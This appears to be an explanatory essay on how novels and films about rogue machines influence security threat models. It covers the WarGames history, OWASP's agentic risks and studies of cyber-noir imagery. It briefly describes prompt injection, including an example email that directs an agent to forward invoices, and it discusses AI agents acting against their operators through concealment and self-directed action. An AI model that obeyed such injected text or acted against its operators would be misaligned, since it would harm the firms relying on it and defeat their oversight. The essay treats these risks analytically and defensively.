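# How fictional images of rogue AI shape the threat models of security practitioners

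## Threat models, fictional images and how one could change the other

People who build, test or defend computer systems plan their work around threat models. A threat model is a structured account of what a team is protecting, what could harm it, by what route, and which defences come first. Now that AI models take actions inside company networks, the AI itself is a possible source of harm. Practitioners discuss that possibility in terms (rogue agents, boxes, escapes) that also appear in decades of novels and films about machines turning on their makers. These stories may help practitioners notice failures they would otherwise miss. They may also draw money and attention away from threats such as stolen passwords. Weighing these effects requires knowing what goes into a threat model and where a story could influence it.

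### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions. An early version, in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, runs roughly: what are you building, what can go wrong with it, what should you do about that, and did you do a decent job of the analysis? The current wording begins "What are we working on?" In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that "building" led teams to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, and that "you" reflected the way an outside consultant talks.

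A firm that wants an AI model to handle its email would answer the first question by drawing the system: which messages the model reads, which folders it can open and whose account it uses. For the second question, the team lists what can go wrong. Shostack deliberately keeps this question loose so that people with no security training can answer it and teams don't waste time arguing over what counts as a threat. The looseness also makes it the question that films can most easily influence. For the third question, the firm has four options with each risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it, for example to an insurer. Sometimes the right answer is to drop a feature. Finally, the team checks its own work. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* requires only a "good enough" job, a standard that Shostack thinks helps beginners but is hard to assess over the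 long run.

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* lists habits that spoil threat modelling. One is a "Tendency to Overfocus", which includes paying too much attention to adversaries. The manifesto does not mention fiction, but a memorable villain would encourage this habit. On the other hand, Adam Shostack has written a book that teaches engineers about threats through *Star Wars*, so at least one leading practitioner finds fiction useful.

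### Ordinary risks and rogue ones

Most computer security deals with mundane risk, meaning harm by ordinary routes such as stolen passwords, excessive permissions, misconfiguration and unpatched software. Carl Windsor, head of information security at the security company Fortinet, described most data loss by insiders as mundane in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). His examples are a sensitive file emailed to the wrong address and an upload to someone's personal cloud storage.

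An insider threat is danger from someone, or something, that already has legitimate access. The insider doesn't have to be malicious. The *insider threat* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes complacent and unintentional acts. The insider may not have to be a person either. One definition under NIST's *insider* entry refers to an "entity" inside the security perimeter, which could cover software, while two others refer to "any person".

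That ambiguity matters more now that firms use AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. Security agencies treat agents as a separate subject. In April, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) joined its Australian counterpart and others in publishing guidance on adopting them carefully. Rex Booth, head of information security at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that "insider" now includes AI agents, but CISA's updated guide to insider threats covers AI only as a tool people use to deceive employees.

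A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. For example, an email might contain a line telling the firm's agent to forward every invoice to a stranger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines the term more broadly, as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

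A rogue AI is an AI system acting against the wishes of those responsible for it. People disagree about whether it must also have a goal of its own. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, lists "Rogue Agents" as one such risk. Three of the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, associate it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. But the vendor Palo Alto Networks, summarizing the same entry in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, refers to "compromised or malicious agents". A compromised agent may only be following an attacker's instructions, so a rogue AI in this sense may differ little from a hijacked account. The disagreement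 became much more prominent in 2026, after AI agents got out of their test environments.

### Routes from an image to a threat model

The simplest thing a story can supply is a word. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* notes that Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is still a source of names for new fears, such as "Frankenfoods". In security, names are also used to sort incidents. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. A team that files this under "excessive permissions" will remove the agent's right to delete things. A team that files it under "rogue agents" may look for software to buy that monitors agents for signs of rebellion. People also use words without believing in the images behind them. Those who report a computer virus, for example, don't think it is a biological one.

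A story can also make one scenario easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes them memorable. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues found this failure in people's judgments about causes of death. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an essay on reasoning, their subjects thought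 accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many people must have noticed that accidental nuclear war felt more likely after a film that portrayed it vividly, but they were appealing to readers' experience and ran no experiment. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) provides experimental evidence on imagined events. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election rated his victory as more likely than did students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. However, students predicting an election are very different from engineers ranking threats, and psychologists still argue about whether the effect comes from how easily people recall things or how much they recall.

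Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that once people have produced one compelling scenario, they find it harder to think of others. This could harm a threat model more than an inflated probability would, because a team can correct the probability later but is unlikely to notice a threat it never listed.

Fictional machines also usually have motives. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that saying an AI "acts" or "decides" implies that it has intentions, and so diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and deploy it. Rehak also denies that current systems have any meaningful agency, which many AI researchers would reject. Even if these systems do have agency, a team preoccupied with an agent's motives may forget to ask who gave it access to the payroll folder. Still, imagining a hostile component is a respectable technique in security, because a team that asks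 what a malicious agent could do with its present permissions will also learn a lot about what an agent could do by mistake.

Stories also attract money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that American officials were defending against attacks that resembled film plots. He uses the term "movie-plot threat" for a vivid, specific scenario that draws security effort away from broader and likelier dangers. In *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*, a section of his blog, he writes that such scenarios "capture the imagination and then the dollars". Schneier (2005) argues in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* that this spending only pays off if officials guess right. If they spend billions on the subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, the money is wasted. He preferred intelligence work, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the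 target is.

Schneier thought officials had good career reasons to guard particular targets. Voters reward visible action, and after an attack everyone will demand to know why that target lacked protection. A security manager choosing AI products probably faces similar incentives. Schneier's point that terrorists can switch to a less defended target also holds for human hackers, but not for accidental deletions, which nobody aims at a target.

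Scholars of science and technology use a broader concept for institutions, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared picture of the future that guides what institutions fund, build and regulate. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, trace it from a 2009 version about nations and their scientific projects to a broader 2015 definition, which requires that people hold the vision collectively and that institutions stabilise it. A popular film or one engineer's fear is therefore not an imaginary by itself. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* adds that imagined futures help justify new investment. Strictly, Jasanoff's definition covers *desirable* futures, which a rogue AI is not, but the Harvard researchers also study dystopias and credit films such as *Godzilla* with helping to define post-war pictures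 of nuclear catastrophe.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applied the concept to AI risk by comparing three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction, pictures a superintelligent AI pursuing its own objectives and wants international limits on development. The investor Marc Andreessen pictures abundance and doesn't want regulators to interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse a technology. Each picture would plausibly direct funding to different projects and attract different recruits, but a close reading of one text per group can't establish that any budget changed. Effects on recruitment may be easier to trace, and the usual example is the 1983 film *WarGames*, about a teenager who dials into a military computer.

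The remaining route, and the one that defenders of science fiction like best, is the search for failures that everyone has overlooked. The idea has some merit. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people treat an event as impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a scenario for it. They cite research by Robert Kates on flood plains, where managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. A good novel about a bigger flood might have helped those managers consider larger losses.

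In a 2009 column quoted by Boing Boing (2009), Schneier criticised the idea of asking science-fiction writers for terrorism scenarios. He attributed the success of the 2001 attacks to poor coordination and control within the FBI and some luck on the attackers' side, rather than to a failure of imagination. He thought more imagination would produce more movie-plot threats and more fear. A story probably helps when a team keeps the failure it depicts and discards the plot, though the two positions together support this only weakly. For example, a threat model should include the possibility that an agent deletes the backups, but not that it does so out of resentment.

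### A worked example

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent that handles its email, and gives the agent access to its files. All figures in this example are invented. The expected yearly loss from an event is its chance of happening in a given year multiplied by its cost.

| What goes wrong | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 20% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
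| Prompt injection | 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Accidental deletion | 15% | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Agent acts against its operator | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 22,000, and the rogue agent accounts for less than a twentieth of it. Now the owner watches a very good film and raises the rogue agent's probability from 0.1% to 2%. Its expected loss becomes 20,000, twice that of stolen credentials, and it moves from last place to first. Any probability above 1% would have put it first, and a tenfold error is easy to make when estimating the probability of an event that nobody at the firm has seen.

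Ridicule can also cause an error. If the firm's engineer has heard enough killer-robot jokes to set the probability at zero, the row disappears. This error is much smaller than the owner's in expected losses, 1,000 against 19,000. But a deleted row tends to stay deleted, even after the firm gives the agent more power. A loss of 1,000,000 might also close a small firm, so it matters beyond its average cost.

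The choice of defence can make the disagreement less important. Suppose the firm can buy one of two defences, each for 5,000 a year. A detector for rogue agents would prevent 80% of the losses in the last row and no others. Narrow permissions would halve the losses from prompt injection, accidental deletion and a rogue agent by letting the agent open only the folders it needs and preventing it from permanently deleting anything.

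| Expected yearly saving, before cost | Rogue chance 0% | Rogue chance 0.1% | Rogue chance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue-agent detector | 0 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Narrow permissions | 5,500 | 6,000 | 15,500 |

The detector is worth its price only if the chance of a rogue agent is above 0.625%, so the firm would have to settle the argument about the film before buying it. Narrow permissions save more than they cost in every column, so the owner and the engineer can agree to buy them without settling that argument. The top row still needs its own defence, because a thief with an employee's password can ignore the agent. Narrow permissions also make the agent less useful.

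OWASP's advice for real systems is similar, and it applies whether or not the AI has motives. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends limiting the damage an agent can do by minimising its tools, what those tools can do, and their permissions. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, said in a September announcement from OWASP (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

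The example supplies the correct probability, which real teams don't have. They have to work with expert opinion and patchy records, and the two can differ widely. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP based its 2026 list three quarters on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on data from 7,714 recorded incidents. Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Misinformation, meaning confident wrong answers that people or other software act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data.

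OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by the effort that teams put into stopping it. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any threat that people overrate. Either way, practitioners can fear a threat more than the record seems to justify without any influence from films, so finding such a gap is weak evidence that fiction influenced them.

### Four tests for a claim of influence

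Showing that fiction changed a threat model requires separate answers to four questions.

1. Did the image come from fiction? Resemblance isn't enough, since engineers and novelists can arrive at the same idea separately, and people were calling each other rogues long before there were computers. Better evidence would be a document that cites the story, or a practitioner who remembers where the idea came from.

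2. Did practitioners take it up? Journalists and politicians may love an image that security teams ignore. Interviews, observation at work and internal documents count for more here than headlines.

3. Did it change a decision? The change might be a new row in the threat model, a different budget or a withdrawn permission. A red-eyed robot on the first slide of an otherwise unchanged plan does not qualify.

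4. Was the change an improvement? This is usually the hardest to answer, because it requires some independent estimate of the risk. The quality of the story doesn't settle it either: a firm that narrows its agent's permissions after a terrible film is still better protected than it was before.

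## What the historical record shows about films, novels and computer security

The best-documented case of a film affecting computer security is *WarGames*, released in the United States on 3 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for unreleased games has his computer dial one telephone number after another. It reaches a machine at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles heading towards North America. He guesses the password, which is the name of the designer's dead son, and starts Global Thermonuclear War, which he thinks is a game. The machine, which the military has put in control of its missiles, continues playing.

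### From Camp David to a directive

Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the next evening. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Kaplan (2016), gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, at a meeting on nuclear arms with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan put down his index cards, recounted the plot, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

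Vessey could answer quickly because other people had worried about the problem for years. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the general's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. Latham knew how deeply American spies had got into Soviet communications, and assumed that the Soviets could do the same to American ones. He later drafted the directive.

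Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force, had worried about computer security longer than most. In April 1967 he presented a paper on the risks of computer networks, warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and roam at will. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the precursor of the internet, begged his superior not to impose a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

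While writing the screenplay for *WarGames* in 1980, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes visited Willis Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. They worried that their plot was implausible because they assumed the military kept its computers off the public telephone lines. Ware told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

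One of the government's own advisers had therefore vouched for the film's break-in that caught the president's attention. Reagan got Ware's warning from the film, and his question then went through Vessey to Latham, an old friend of Ware's who already agreed with him. In this case, fiction mostly gave experts a way to reach someone who hadn't been listening to them.

### How much the film changed

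Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the NSA's own history, leaves *WarGames* out of his account of the directive's origins. Ware had alerted the agency's director to the problem in the 1960s, and in 1972 a team testing a Defense Intelligence Agency system took control of it from a distant terminal. The Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center at the NSA in January 1981, more than two years before the film. Johnson attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping on American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the Walker spy ring, fear of computer break-ins, and pressure from a group of National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid. This explanation can't be entirely right, because by Johnson's own dating John Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

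An official's note in CIA papers, dated 7 September 1983, accompanies a draft of the *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official wrote that deGraffenreid had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and that the group first met on 29 August. That was less than twelve weeks after Reagan questioned Vessey. The official added that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

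This timing fits Kaplan's story, but it also fits an ordinary revision of a policy nearly six years old. Further notes from the CIA (1983) and early 1984 show that computers were then almost dropped from the policy. The CIA's deputy director had the draft limited to communications security. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new version that restored computer security and contained, as one official complained, "all the things we were against in the earlier version". The film may still have helped to put computer security on the agenda originally.

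Papers like these can establish the order of events, and together with Kaplan's interviews they make a good case that people at the top of government took the film seriously. They can't show what would have happened if Reagan hadn't seen it. The NSA would still have wanted the job, and somebody would probably have revised the 1977 directive eventually. Most plausibly, the film brought the problem to Reagan's attention sooner than Ware and Latham could have, while they and their colleagues supplied the content of the policy.

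Repeated retellings of this story add less support than they might seem to, because some share a source. MEL Magazine's oral history of the film quotes the scene from Kaplan's book, and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also relies on Kaplan. Reagan was also an unusual viewer, and another president might not have acted on *WarGames*. New America reports that his speech announcing a missile shield, ten weeks before the screening, took language directly from a council led by two science-fiction writers, Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven.

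### The machine and the teenager

*WarGames* contains two threats that call for different defences. One is a machine that may start a war because people have let it make a decision it doesn't understand. The other is a teenager with a modem and a guessed password. The critic Roger Ebert, quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, took the threat from the machine as the film's message, and expected a "sublimely confident" thinking machine to blow everyone up sooner or later.

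Reagan's question could have referred to either half of the film. In Kaplan's text, the quotation ends at "really happen?", and the next sentence, about someone breaking into sensitive computers, is outside the quotation marks. New America puts that sentence inside them, which makes Reagan appear to have asked specifically about hackers. He may have meant that, but it is also possible that Vessey and Latham, who had a ready answer about break-ins, determined which half of the film the government would worry about.

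The directive deals only with break-ins and eavesdropping. It warns of interception and "unauthorized electronic access" by foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals. No published provision concerns a computer that launches missiles, or automated decisions of any kind. Paragraph 12 is still missing from the released text, but in an undated White House draft it covers foreign purchases of property that might threaten American communications, so it is unlikely to concern a rogue machine. Policy-makers kept the film's route of attack, a telephone line into a sensitive computer, but had spies in mind rather than a teenager.

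The neglected half of the plot had real precedents. In November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack after a training scenario got into the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Two years before the film came out, the Pentagon's head of research testified about NORAD's computer failures to the House Subcommittee on Legislation and National Security (1981). Both false alarms were closer to misconfiguration and bad hardware, and neither involved a machine with goals of its own. Such faults are mundane risks even when they could lead to nuclear war.

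### What Congress did with the film

New America also reports that lawmakers watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on hacking. Its claim that the film led to the first version of America's main anti-hacking law is too strong. The House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights' *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

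In the summer of 1983 the press discovered the 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee, named after the local area code, who had been getting into other people's computers. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from the Los Alamos laboratory, describes several days of hearings that year on the 414s and other enthusiasts. The computer specialist Goodfellow (1983), who testified that September, wrote to several mailing lists that the group's activities and the media "hoopla" that followed had been giving hacking a bad name. Because the film and the 414s appeared within the same few months, their effects on Congress are hard to separate.

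Congress heard fairly sober evidence about computer crime. Floyd Clarke of the FBI prepared testimony for October, and a draft survives in the White House's *Computer Crime* (1983) file. In it, Clarke reported that the bureau had noticed no dramatic increase in computer crime, but admitted that nobody knew its true extent. In most of the FBI's cases, the culprit had permission to use the computer and had exceeded or misused it. Teenage hackers were not typical, though in 1980 the FBI had identified a group of New York middle-school pupils who used their school's computer to enter more than 20 others and destroyed a Canadian firm's billing and inventory figures.

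The subcommittee that held these hearings agreed. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) complains that media attention "consistently focuses" on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat comes from people with authorised access. Its members recommended stronger clearance procedures for federal staff who handled sensitive data, and training on computer abuse. This focus on insiders is very different from the film. Members of Congress could evidently take an interest in a vivid scenario, call expert witnesses, and produce a less dramatic but better list of risks. That is evidence against a simple version of the worry that movie plots distort threat models, although undramatic risks probably get more attention in hearings with expert witnesses than in most budget meetings.

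Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in October 1984. Kaplan writes that the directive NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones, but the directive's text is narrower. Officials were to ensure that private firms were "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted", and they could not inspect another department's facilities without its approval. The directive did, however, make the NSA's director, whose main job was spying, responsible for approving standards across much of government.

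A CIA analyst's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, which set a draft beside the 1977 directive, had already questioned whether a military agency should pursue such a goal and whether the proposed managers could represent the whole government's interest in privacy. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at GAO, was more favorable, calling NSDD-145 a positive step and broadly in line with the House subcommittee's recommendations. In October 1986, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* extended federal policy further into civilian areas.

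Representative Jack Brooks of Texas led the opposition. The congressional index to the *Computer Security Act* lists Latham and the NSA's director, William Odom, among the witnesses at a House hearing in February 1987. The act passed that year and made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for the security of civilian government systems, while the NSA kept responsibility for national-security systems. Johnson adds that the NSA kept a strong advisory role because the bureau lacked expertise.

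NSDD-145, the most famous policy to come out of a hacker film, lasted about three years in its original form. It ended because of a dispute over who should protect computer systems, a question *WarGames* does not address. According to Kaplan, when intruders began breaking into government systems in the 1990s, senior officials were shocked by what they saw as a new threat. They had forgotten NSDD-145 or had never heard of it.

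### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years after Reagan's question, President Joe Biden also watched a film at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which in the opening scenes tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The agency published its report on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

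The report is genuine, but the headlines that followed overstated it. Reed said the film added to worries Biden already had, and the same article mentions other causes, such as fake images of the president and software that clones voices. The government had also begun working on AI well before the film's release in July 2023. The White House published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022 and called in the heads of AI companies in May 2023.

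Biden is not known to have asked an official to check whether the film's plot was realistic, as Reagan asked Vessey, and no one has traced any provision of Biden's order to the film. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and it also covered fraud, discrimination and jobs. The possibility of a rogue AI sinking a submarine would be one reason to want such tests, but officials had many others. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

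### The raid on Steve Jackson Games

Investigators can also mistake fiction for evidence. On 1 March 1990, the US Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a role-playing game publisher in Austin, Texas. Agents took computers and the draft of *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a rule book for games about hackers in a grim future. According to the firm's owner, Steve Jackson, an agent told him the next day that the book was "a handbook for computer crime".

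According to the court record, the agents who raided the publisher were looking for a document that a hacker had copied from the company BellSouth. The document described the 911 emergency telephone system. The game book's author, Loyd Blankenship, worked for Jackson and helped run an electronic bulletin board that had carried the document. The agents found the book because of the raid, whereas in the popular version of the story they raided the publisher because they mistook the game for a manual. Their reported remarks about the book suggest that, once they were looking for hackers, an invented hacker's equipment list seemed incriminating.

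In 1993 a federal judge ruled that the Secret Service had violated laws protecting publishers' materials and stored electronic messages, and awarded Jackson's firm about $50,000 in damages plus legal costs. Nobody charged the firm with a crime. In a related case, prosecutors had exaggerated the value of the 911 document, though not because of science fiction. They valued it at nearly $80,000, and dropped the charges after the defence showed that the telephone industry sold similar information to the public for about $13.

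### Where the words came from

Fiction's influence is easier to trace in individual words than in policies, because engineers sometimes record where they got a word. The clearest case is *worm*. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described programs that spread across a network looking for idle computers to put to work. They credited the name to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" runs loose through a national data network. One night a small worm of their own went wrong, and they arrived to find "100 dead machines scattered about the building". They stopped it with a special message built in for emergencies. The novel gave them the name and possibly some caution, but the lesson about emergency stops came from the accident.

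The term *virus* is harder to trace to fiction. In David Gerrold's 1972 novel *When HARLIE Was One*, a program called VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it finds another computer, much as the boy's machine does in *WarGames*. Fred Cohen, then a student at the University of Southern California, began experiments with real viruses in November 1983. In his 1984 paper, he credits the name to his teacher, Leonard Adleman, and not to a novel. Adleman may have read Gerrold, or he may have taken the word from biology, as Gerrold presumably did. In Cohen's tests, the virus gained full control of a shared computer in under half an hour on average, and the administrators then banned further experiments. Cohen called the ban a fear reaction, and the demonstration was enough to cause that fear without any influence from fiction.

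A name taken from fiction doesn't always affect the remedy. In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread through several thousand computers on the early internet. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University called it a worm in his analysis, while Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis of MIT argued that it was a virus. All three found that it got in through software flaws and weak passwords, which administrators had to fix whatever they called the program.

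William Gibson coined the word *cyberspace* for his 1982 story "Burning Chrome" and made it famous in his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. He later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless", and that vagueness may have made it convenient for officials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff statement *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) covered, among other things, the computers that track military supplies. The American military later classed cyberspace as a domain of warfare, alongside land, sea, air and outer space. The word's fictional origin and its official adoption are both well established. It is much less clear that the word changed what anyone protected, since the supply computers needed protection whether or not officials used it.

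The same books introduced readers to *ICE*, short for "intrusion countermeasures electronics", a defence that can kill an intruder. Gibson credited the term to his friend Tom Maddox. It appeared in a few product names but never became standard vocabulary. Security engineers used *firewall* instead, which builders had long used for a wall that stops a fire from spreading. A programmer in *WarGames* also says "firewall", a few years before the word became common among network engineers. That line is weak evidence of the film's influence, because the engineers could have taken the word from construction.

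*Jailbreak* has a similar history. The word meant an escape from prison long before computers. Unix administrators were already calling a restricted part of a system a "jail" when, in 2007, hackers broke out of one on the first iPhone and called the result a jailbreak. The word later spread to tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Like *box* and *escape*, it suggests that the software is a prisoner, or at least that the user is an accomplice, but the image came from prisons through system administration.

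The term *kill switch* originally meant a cut-off for an engine or other machine, and fiction writers borrowed it from engineers. In 1998 Gibson and Maddox wrote an episode of *The X-Files* about a rogue AI, called "Kill Switch". Someone who first encountered the term there might well assume that it originally meant a defence against thinking machines.

A resemblance between fiction and a real system doesn't prove that one influenced the other. Britain's military satellites share the name Skynet with the defence computer that tries to exterminate humanity in *The Terminator* (1984). The Ministry of Defence can't have taken the name from the film, because the first Skynet satellite went into orbit in November 1969. The earlier date doesn't show that the film's director, James Cameron, took the name from the satellites, since two people naming a military network in the sky could easily have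 chosen the same one independently.

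## Studies of how security professionals use images and names

Dark Trace, Digital Shadows, Dark Cubed, Carbon Black and Dark Matter are all cybersecurity companies. They evidently prefer to look sinister, although firms that sell protection usually try to look reassuring. In *Cyber-noir* (2019), the international relations scholar James Shires traces this preference to film noir, the American crime films of the 1940s in which the detective is often not much better than the criminal. Shires defines cyber-noir as the use of noir looks and themes in the way security experts write and talk. These looks and themes include many from science fiction, since the two genres have mixed in films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*.

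### Dark maps and hooded figures

Shires mainly studies texts that security experts produce: company reports, specialist news sites, blogs and the screens of security software. He reads them as discourse, asking what kinds of people and conduct their words and pictures present as normal.

Several security companies publish live "attack maps", which show neon flashes travelling between countries on a dark map of the world. One makes a "pew-pew" sound. The companies usually count reconnaissance and scanning as attacks, which overstates the number of attacks. But Shires cites interviews with people who use the maps, which suggest that the maps are mainly advertising for customers. A firm that shows visitors an alarming map may therefore not use it to plan its defences.

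The hooded hacker at a keyboard has even less to do with expert knowledge. The stock photograph reportedly first appeared in 2008. Commercial artists make most of these pictures, and one photographer told an interviewer that he knew nothing about hacking and worked from "pure imagination". He gave his models balaclavas partly so that facial-recognition software wouldn't associate their faces with crime. Security experts put such pictures in their reports. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017, it left its profile pictures blank. A security news site supplied silhouettes in overcoats and fedoras, which other reports copied.

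Names work in much the same way. Each company that tracks a hacking group gives it a codename, and Shires reports that analysts choose these about as often as marketing departments do. CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Fancy Bear and draws it with glowing red eyes and a fur hat. A security writer quoted by Shires says such names help defenders see themselves as "some kind of super heroes" during long hours of tedious investigation. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, called one method of finding a chat user's internet address Photon Torpedo, after a *Star Trek* weapon. Senior Pentagon officials rejected the name C3PO as a "stupid acronym", but the Pentagon did call a project to move its data to the cloud JEDI.

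Some companies have names that hint at rougher methods. Rendition Infosec, run by a former NSA employee, shares a word with extraordinary rendition, the American practice of secretly moving terrorism suspects between countries for interrogation. Another firm, also run by a former NSA employee, calls itself [redacted], brackets included.

### Does the style change what people do?

Shires argues that experts' embrace of noir is the deepest difficulty in distinguishing legitimate from malicious activity, a distinction on which cybersecurity depends. In his view, this embrace makes hacking back (breaking into an attacker's systems in return), undercover intelligence work and visits to criminal forums seem normal, even necessary. He accepts that the distinction is also hard to draw for other reasons. Both sides use the same tools. Penetration testers, for example, break into a client's systems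 with permission, using methods that would be criminal without it. Governments also call their own spying legitimate and their rivals' spying malicious.

That is a claim about conduct, and the evidence for it is thin. Kevin Mandia, head of a security company, told a House subcommittee in 2013 that if there is a dead body on the ground in cyberspace, no police will come running. Shires compares this to the opening of a film noir. But Mandia's company investigated Chinese espionage, so he had good reason to complain about absent police regardless of his taste in films. Shires also visited a security company beside a former launderette, whose sign the staff had kept because it reminded them of the spy cartoon *Archer*. Shires says they thought the location suited their undercover work, so the joke seems more likely to have come from the work than to have shaped it.

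His most dramatic example is Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017 by registering an internet address it used. His sudden fame led other experts and American investigators to follow a trail of online names, including "hackblack" and "blackhole", to a banking virus called Kronos. US authorities arrested him, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to time served. The names helped people find him, but nothing in the case shows that a liking for the word "black" led him to write malware.

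The influence could easily run the other way, if people who already enjoy breaking into things pick names to match. Former spies may also bring the methods and sense of humour from their old jobs. HackerOne is an awkward case for Shires because it has kept the glamour of the word "hacker" while running a strictly contractual business in which companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. A proper test would compare dark-named and plain-named firms with similar staff and customers, and check which hack back.

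Shires concedes that he used few images and no tightly defined set of texts, and that he covered only the United States and Britain. He recommends interviews and longer observation of practitioners at work. In his theory, there are no facts outside discourse against which to compare a representation. He doesn't treat this as a problem, but anyone deciding what to spend on a threat needs to make that comparison. He does establish that practitioners use these images themselves and don't just see them in the newspapers. But nearly all the villains he discusses are human, so we can learn little from his study about machines that turn on their owners.

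### Whose fault it is in the films

Dunn Cavelty and Holloway (2018), in *Cyberthreats in Popular Visual Culture*, studied the films and television series themselves. They searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords such as "hacker" and "cyberwar", and sorted the Western and Asian titles they chose into three groups by the kind of threat. In the first, a machine is out of control. In the second, people use computers as weapons, usually against power stations, transport or banks. In the third, which includes most of the Asian titles, the danger comes from whoever hoards or manipulates data.

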